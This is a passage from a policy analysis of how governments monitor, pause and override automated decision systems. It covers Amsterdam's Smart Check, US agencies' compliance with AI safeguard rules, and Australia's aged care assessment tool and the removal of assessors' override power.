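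The limit is higher for small groups. If 30 of the 300 sampled decisions concern people born abroad and the officials who redo the cases find no errors in those 30, the error rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the officials notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit for the whole caseload doubles to 2%.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

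An agency should write down before launch what result would make it pause the system, because once the system is running, someone will explain away a bad month as unusual. The benefits agency might redo 300 random decisions each month and pause if it finds two or more serious errors. If the true serious error rate were 2%, the agency would pause in 98% of months. If the rate were 0.1%, it would pause in about 4% of months, with roughly a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

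That is tolerable if a pause does little harm. If the fraud screen were paused, officials would keep paying claimants while they investigated. The screen flags about 94 innocent households and 31 fraudulent ones a week, so pausing it needlessly for a week would let about 31 fraudulent households keep their money a little longer. Stopping a faulty screen a week late would put about 94 more innocent households at risk.

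The people who first notice a fault seldom have the power to stop the system, and the manager who does may have committed a budget to it. One answer is to make stopping easier than restarting. For example, the head of the appeals team could pause one type of adverse decision on the day a fault is noticed, but only someone outside the programme could approve a restart, after seeing evidence that the fault was fixed. In clinical trials, an independent committee similarly reviews results as they arrive and can recommend ending the trial, so the decision does not depend on researchers who hope the drug works.

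### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to score applications for welfare benefits and flag those to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer honest people, and it took more care than most. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project.

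In early tests the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Its developers changed the weight given to past cases in the training data, and the gap largely closed. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on live applications for about three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it did not prove better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project later that year, after spending about €500,000.

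People disagree about what the pilot proved. Opponents on the council thought the city would still have been treating people who asked for help as suspects, even if it had fixed the bias. Supporters of careful automation can say that the safeguards worked, because the city found the problem in three months and acted on it. They can also object that the work went back to caseworkers, whose biases now get less scrutiny than the model's did. A short pilot produces few wrong flags in any one group, so the reversal may partly have been chance.

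The pilot can't settle whether a fair welfare fraud model is possible. The city only needed to know whether this model was better than its caseworkers, and it had no good evidence that it was. The objection about caseworkers is strong, though. The city had already built tools to measure wrong flags by group, so it had strong reason to keep using them on its own staff.

### The American duty to stop, and how agencies met it

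M-25-21 gives US federal agencies an unusually clear duty to "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI use that did not meet the minimum practices by 3 April 2026. A missing practice triggers this duty, whatever the system's results. The memo also directs agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but does not define that level. A fraud screen with an impact assessment, trained operators and an appeals process could therefore comply even if three quarters of its flags were wrong.

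The best national total comes from federal agencies' 2025 inventories, in which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline for managing AI risk (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

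| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | All safeguard fields filled in; four other uses retired or moved back to development |
| Labor | 1 | Reported as compliant |
| NASA | 1 | Independent review not finished |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | No information on appeals for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Some requirements unmet; another use relabelled as not high-impact |
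| Energy | None of its 2 deployed uses kept the label | Both relabelled as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security | More than 50 at various stages | No update until July |

The Departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, and Commerce had also posted no update when the article appeared. Homeland Security's figure comes from FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). In it, Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT asked what happened to the department's undocumented uses between April and July.

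Waivers were rare. FedScoop gives only one example, a document search tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. The department waived independent review for the tool, even though it labels the tool as not high-impact, which means no review was required. Agencies received no extensions because M-25-21 has no procedure for granting them. Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* explains that agencies could ask for more time under the 2024 memorandum.

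Agencies also had less conspicuous ways to keep a system running, such as deciding that it was not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 uses that belonged to a presumed high-impact category but that agencies had determined were not high-impact. Many agencies said that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Friedler told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when a system informs a person, and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

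*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) criticizes Homeland Security for relying on human review to avoid the high-impact label, although under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact with or without human review. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel office similarly advised agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, even though pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

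An agency could also call a system a pilot, since pilots are exempt. In July, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence plate tool back to pilot status and removed the entries on its safeguards, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. Some relabelling is surely correct, as with the Department of Energy's two cases, which were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. Agencies also stopped using some systems. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending. ICE gave no public reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it retired the score because of the deadline, poor results or something else.

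A new Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of banned uses. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), CDT's Tom Bowman said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and objected that the waivers need no independent review and never expire. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on paper they can't set aside M-25-21. The National Archives, by contrast, limits waivers to "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

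Vought gives the power to waive safeguards to the officer whose job is to "champion" the agency's use of AI. That officer can't delegate the power, so it is at least clear who is responsible. But an officer who has spent a year promoting a system is a poor judge of whether it should run without a safeguard. An inspector general or a civil rights office would be a better choice, or the officer could at least be required to get their agreement.

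### How complete the public registers are

All these American figures depend on what agencies chose to list. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, and told FedScoop that it had changed its reporting, not its use of AI. The inventories leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and they also miss systems that should be listed. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot could flag loans as fraudulent. Managers said that it was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed.

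Even a complete entry gives an affected person little information. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) forbids agencies to withhold a use just to avoid embarrassment, and requires them to count waivers even for uses they keep secret. But most of its questions about safeguards are multiple choice. An agency must report whether it monitors a system and whether people can appeal, but doesn't have to give an error rate or the number of appeals. Agencies answer these questions only for high-impact uses that they have fully deployed.

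A department can fill in the required fields of an AI inventory and still leave readers unable to judge how well its enforcement tools work. This may explain why two reviews of Homeland Security's inventory sound so different. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department has failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

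Britain asks for more detail but began with far fewer entries. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies describe what a tool does, how officials use it and what risks it poses. The government made these records mandatory for central departments in 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 had been published by January 2025. Departments have published more since, but they may still be using tools they haven't recorded.

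Canada's scored impact assessments are the most useful documents, but there are only a few dozen of them. A separate federal register, first published in November 2025, lists about 400 AI systems. Part of the gap is legitimate, since many of those systems play no part in decisions about people and the directive exempts some institutions and older software. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a system lacks an assessment because it doesn't need one or because nobody wrote it. Schneier, in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, wants the United States to adopt assessments like Canada's, and suggests that Canada add a public comment period and require agencies to answer the comments before they begin using AI for a sensitive purpose.

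A register would help affected people more if each entry showed how many decisions the agency checked in its latest sample, how many of those were seriously wrong, and when the agency last paused the system. An agency that monitors properly already has this information.

### Whether the agency can still work without the system

The power to stop a system is of little use if nobody can do the work without it. This *institutional reliance* builds up even when each official checks every case carefully. Experienced staff leave, the instructions for doing the work manually go out of date, and one supplier becomes the only party that understands the process.

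At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about IT tools, which he wanted to give minimal privileges and monitor continuously. But staffing limits human oversight in a benefits office too. Reviewing 100,000 allowances at half an hour each takes about 31 officials. If software handles 90% of them, three officials can do the rest. Once the other 28 have gone, switching the software off creates a backlog of 90,000 cases a year.

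The best evidence on individual skills comes from outside government. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics between the two periods may explain the drop. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was still fairly good. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument.

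*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes the case closest to a benefits office, an accounting firm that had relied on software for years to manage records of clients' fixed assets. When the firm withdrew the software, its accountants found they no longer understood the task well enough to do it themselves. None of these studies involved caseworkers, and one firm is a small sample. But a caseworker who has spent five years approving awards calculated by software has had as little practice at calculating them as those accountants had at their own task.

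The most useful remedy is to have officials decide a random share of cases without the software. Deciding 5% of the 100,000 allowances by hand would take 2,500 hours, the work of one and a half officials. Officials would stay in practice, new staff could learn from these cases, and the agency could keep comparing the software's decisions with those of its officials. Some people in that 5% might get a slower or worse decision, so the agency should stop doing this for any type of case where the software proves clearly better, and have officials practise on closed files instead.

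The agency also needs written manual procedures and a plan for the first weeks after a stop, when it will not have enough staff. For the allowance, it could keep paying everyone at the current rate while officials deal only with new claims and reported changes. Some overpayments would continue, but nobody would lose rent money because the system had been stopped.

Dependence on a supplier is harder to undo. Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed systems for which US agencies disclosed the developer. Contract rights to logs and data make it possible for an agency to leave a supplier, but the agency needs someone who can read them. Since the start of 2025, the federal government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

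## Australia's aged care assessment tool, 2025 to 2026

Australia's federal government pays for help at home, such as physiotherapy or assistance with showering, so that older people can delay or avoid moving into residential care. On 1 November 2025 it began a new programme for this, Support at Home. Software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) sets each newly assessed person's funding level and priority. A trained assessor still gathers the facts, and may spend three hours with one person, but can't change the funding level even if it looks wrong. Reviewers of other systems often do have the power to disagree, but too little time or information to use it.

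### How answers become a funding level

The assessor asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, enters the answers in the tool and, if needed, uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests. The assessor then runs the algorithm.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal emails and briefing papers released under freedom of information law, describes how the algorithm works. It first considers what a person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help. For example, a man who can't shower or cook unaided has more unmet need if he lives alone than if he lives with a daughter who helps him with both. If the man living alone also falls often, that might count as a compounding factor and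 raise his funding further.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* says the tool uses a "rules-based algorithm". That description fits the parts on abilities and existing help, whose criteria are in the Aged Care Rules 2025. But the tool handles compounding factors with regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight, normally derived from past data. The Rules don't include these equations, so a lawyer couldn't calculate a client's result from the Rules alone.

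The algorithm places people in one of eight levels of ongoing Support at Home funding, refers them to a separate programme for simpler needs, or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing help. Another algorithm assigns people approved for Support at Home a priority category, which affects how long they wait. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during the ten-month wait he had been given.

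The assessor's written notes affect neither result. If an assessor writes that a woman's husband does all the lifting and is about to have surgery, the note can shape her support plan, but it can't raise her funding unless one of the tool's set questions captures the same fact.

### Who removed the override, and why

A Senate committee questioned officials about the tool on 1 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*). According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Greg Pugh, the senior official for home support, said the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. That puts the decision in about the first half of 2024. Pugh couldn't say when officials had first briefed the government on using an algorithm.

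Assessors learned of the decision much later. According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the department's early guidance had promised them an override. The released papers include talking points for calls made on the eve of the new law to the organisations that employ assessors. Officials were to explain that the override now applied only to residential care and to certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. For ongoing help at home, assessors had to accept the algorithm's result. The department planned a meeting the following week to discuss the change, when the new system would already be running.

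The talking points give a legal reason. The Aged Care Act 2024 requires officials to classify people by the method in the Rules, and the department concluded that section 81-10 of the Rules doesn't allow a different level. This explains why an assessor can't depart from the result, but not why the government wanted rules that strict.

Pugh gave fairness as the policy reason. He told the committee that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

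The regional figures are good evidence of inconsistency, since differences in people's health could hardly explain the whole gap. The unspent money is weaker evidence. People may also not spend it because they can't find a care worker or are saving it for when they get worse.

But an inconsistent system doesn't by itself justify banning overrides. The government could have made the algorithm's result the default and let assessors depart from it with written reasons. Assessors could override the algorithm in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. A larger trial could have measured how much consistency the ban added by comparing results with and without overrides.

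### What the trials tested

The department's main evidence is a live trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months. The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 to adjust the classification algorithm. The talking points cite the trial's 22,000 assessments in response to the question of how anyone knows the algorithm will give the correct result. The prepared answer also includes a promise of monitoring, but no error rate.

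The 2023 trial collected data for building a classification system. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed those data for the department, and its report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry did not review the modelling, and considered it outside its scope to judge whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It urged the department to do more validation, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect anyone's funding.

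Taylor Fry also understood that "substantial testing" would come before implementation and would inform how much of the decision a human kept. That order is sensible, but the government had settled the human's role by the 2024-25 budget, before most of the 200,000 assessments took place. Webster, in *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, adds that officials told senators the algorithm now in use had no live trial before its launch. Webster is an opposition MP, but Liao's account of the same hearing agrees.

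The trial data provide little evidence of how well the tool classifies people with depression or incontinence. Fewer than 3% of participants, at most about 660 people, completed the scales for depression or for either type of incontinence. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because the others didn't meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors also gave few participants the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

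A commentary in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, argues that each of the 11 validated tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. They may compound, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The commentary's stronger complaint is that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people need or what happens to them afterwards. A test can be valid for detecting depression and still be a poor guide to how many hours of help someone should get.

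The department could have used the 2024-25 assessments to measure how often the algorithm placed people too low. Assessors could have recorded the level they would choose, and a panel of clinicians could have judged a random sample of the cases where the algorithm disagreed. If even 2% of 200,000 people a year were placed too low, 4,000 people would get too little help. The 2% is invented, but the department needed a measured figure before it took away the override.

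### What assessors can still do

An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision. Independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure assessors had filled in the tool properly. By her account, the assessor decides that the answers are accurate, and the funding level follows from them.

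Officials still have some influence, because a wrong answer produces a wrong level and they can catch errors such as a typing mistake or a misunderstood question. Checking the answers is worthwhile because about 24% of assessments took place by phone, where an assessor can't see how someone gets out of a chair. But if every answer is correct and the level is still plainly too low, the delegate has to approve it.

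An assessor in that position may be tempted to change the answers, as Colorado's eligibility workers did. There is no public evidence that Australian assessors do this. If they did, their clients might get the right help, but the tool would seem to the department to be working, and the department would have false data to use in improving it.

The department planned to monitor overrides, but mainly to stop improper ones. The override button stayed in the software for the permitted services. According to the talking points, officials would track its use as part of managing assessment organisations' contracts, at first with a "supportive and educational approach". Officials can also use an override log to find where an algorithm fails, but a department that treats most overrides as breaches of guidance will record few of them. At the April hearing, officials couldn't say how often delegates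 had challenged the algorithm's result.

### Review requests and their outcomes

An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days from receiving the decision to request a review. A delegate who finds an error in an assessment has 42 days from the decision to request a correction. People made about 800 review requests in the first five months and 989 by about early June, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. The monthly rate rose about tenfold. Politicians describe the rise as nearly sixfold, but that figure compares a seven-month total with a twelve-month total.

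| | By the April 2026 hearing | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | About 800 | 989 |
| Finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision upheld | Not reported | 92 |
| Withdrawn | Not reported | 215 |
| No legal standing | Not reported | 102 |

The June outcomes add up to 541, so Liao's figures don't account for 65 of the finalised requests. The department changed the decision in 59% of the 224 requests that ended with it either upholding or changing the decision, which is 22% of all finalised requests.

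Neither figure is the tool's error rate. If the department kept to its 2024-25 pace, it made roughly 117,000 assessments in those seven months, so fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. Those who did probably had stronger cases than average, as with other appeals. Publicity and a new programme with new charges may explain part of the rise in requests. Still, a tenfold increase should have prompted the department to check the assessments of a random sample of people who didn't ask for a review.

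A review also has limited power over the algorithm. The Rules that bind the delegate presumably bind the reviewer too, so most successful reviews probably involved correcting an answer and running the tool again. Someone whose answers were right, but whose needs the formula doesn't capture, would gain little from a review.

Other complaints came through industry bodies and Parliament. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers earn more when their clients have more funding, so they have an interest in finding under-assessment, but they also see clients often enough to notice it. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that on 9 February 2026 the independent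 MP Monique Ryan asked the Minister for Aged Care, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care". In March, Rae said the tool was "doing a good job".

The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. Robodebt had no legal basis, whereas the problem with the IAT is that the law prevents assessors from correcting the algorithm's results.

The department has fixed at least one of the tool's faults for a whole group of patients. The tool repeatedly underrated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, though the disease can disable someone within months. On 3 June 2026, seven months after the tool became mandatory, the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have helped the first such patient in November. But the new pathway covers every patient with the diagnosis, including those whose assessor wouldn't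 have known how fast the disease progresses.

### The Ombudsman's report

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began investigating complaints about the tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that the investigation would not examine the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

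The Ombudsman published its findings on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information didn't adequately explain how answers produced results.

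The Ombudsman's report is strong evidence that the system lacks a way to correct mistakes. But the Ombudsman did not check the algorithm's results for clinical accuracy or work out how often they were wrong, so critics who cite the report as proof that the algorithm is inaccurate go further than the Ombudsman did.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to give people plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and to make the business rules and algorithms public. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The government as a whole seems more responsible for this second failure, since a health department can hardly set up a national auditor by itself.

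Officials in the department had discussed transparency before the launch. In an internal email of 19 October 2025, one official discussed the royal commission's recommendation and wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". These descriptions can both be right, because a regression equation is easy to inspect for anyone who has it, but a person without it can see only a questionnaire and a result.

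On 6 October 2026, shortly before the Ombudsman's report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. If they can, an advocate could enter a client's answers, confirm the level and find out which answer kept it low.

In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 live trials and the 200,000 later assessments. It has also argued that funds are limited and that standard assessments share them out consistently and equitably. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. They still have some value, because a question that worked in 2023 probably still works, but they can't show how the present algorithm performs when nobody is allowed to overrule it.

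The main recommendation was legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit the government to act, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### The Senate's bill and the government's alternative

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, had already introduced a bill to restore the override, with the Greens and Pocock as co-sponsors. It would let qualified assessors overturn a result when they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a new assessment if they thought the algorithm had got their case wrong.

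The Senate passed the bill in mid-2026. The Greens, Pocock and One Nation supported it and Labor voted against it, according to Wallace's *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*. Like Kate Chaney's bill, the bill can't pass the House of Representatives without government votes. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* accuses the government of blocking it there. On 18 August the Senate also agreed to a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), but such a motion has no legal force.

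Around the time of the vote on the bill, the government announced it would allow changes to results in "extenuating circumstances". It also added an escalation pathway for complex cases where the funding doesn't seem to match the person's needs. According to Liao, this pathway lets assessors change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called it "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and the government to clarify how people can appeal. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, fourteen months after assessors lost the override.

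In November 2026 the Senate committee published an interim report. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) says the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people pay towards their care. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays and for premature admissions to hospitals and residential care.

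The tool can't be the only cause of those delays, because about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, the month before the override ended. The average wait was 53.5 days. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) also found that the programme was often speeding up people's decline, but it listed long waits, charges to clients and rising prices as causes alongside flaws in the tool. Restoring the override would address only one of these causes.

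An independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities is due to report in the first half of 2027. The government has promised to publish the report and table it in Parliament.

### A full override or a narrower route

| | Full override | Exceptional-circumstances route |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Differences between assessors and regions could return | Nearly everyone keeps the standard result |
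| Cost | Higher, especially if assessors can only raise funding or priority | Lower for the programme; some costs may move to hospitals |
| Accuracy | Depends on whether assessors overrule the right results | Improves only the cases that someone escalates |
| Agency | The person who carried out the assessment can act on it | Depends on who can start a review and who decides it |

The department's worry about cost is reasonable. The Senate's bill is aimed at under-assessment, so assessors' corrections would mostly raise spending. If the total budget stayed the same, more money for one person would mean a longer wait for someone else. The effect is even more direct with priority categories, since moving one person up a queue moves others down. Some of the extra spending might be offset, though, because someone who gets enough help to stay at home may not need a hospital bed.

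Which option is more accurate depends on how well assessors spot wrong results. Suppose the tool is used to assess 100,000 people a year and puts 10,000 at the wrong level. With a full override, assessors change 8,000 results, correcting 5,000 wrong ones and making 3,000 right ones wrong, which leaves 8,000 people at the wrong level. Under the narrower route, a specialist panel changes only 1,000 results, correcting 900 and getting 100 wrong, which leaves 9,200. The full override therefore leaves fewer people at the wrong level, even though a much larger share of the panel's changes are correct.

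If the assessors corrected only 3,500 wrong results and changed 4,500 correct ones to wrong ones, 11,000 people would be at the wrong level, more than with no override. Experiments on reviewers show this can happen. But conditions here are better than in most of those experiments because the assessors, like the child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, know things the software doesn't use, including everything in their own notes.

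The review due in 2027 could replace these invented figures with real ones. In a few thousand new assessments, assessors could record the level they would choose before seeing the algorithm's result. Where the two differed, a panel could judge which level was right without knowing which came from the assessor and which from the algorithm. This would measure both the tool's errors and the assessors', which neither the 22,000 trials nor the Ombudsman's investigation did.

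Until then, the government could keep the full override but limit its risks by requiring assessors to name the fact the tool missed, asking a second assessor to approve large increases, and publishing override rates by region. If one region overrode 30% of results and its neighbour 5%, the department would know where to look for the old inconsistency. If assessors everywhere kept naming the same missing fact, as they might have done with motor neurone disease, the department could add it to the tool.

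How much power older people have depends more on the details of the option the government picks than on which one it picks. An assessor's override helps someone who doesn't know how to complain, but not if the assessor is careless or never saw the problem. The bill's requirement for an explanation and right to reassessment would give older people a way to act on their own. The government could add both to the narrower option by January, and could let older people and their advocates start a review themselves.
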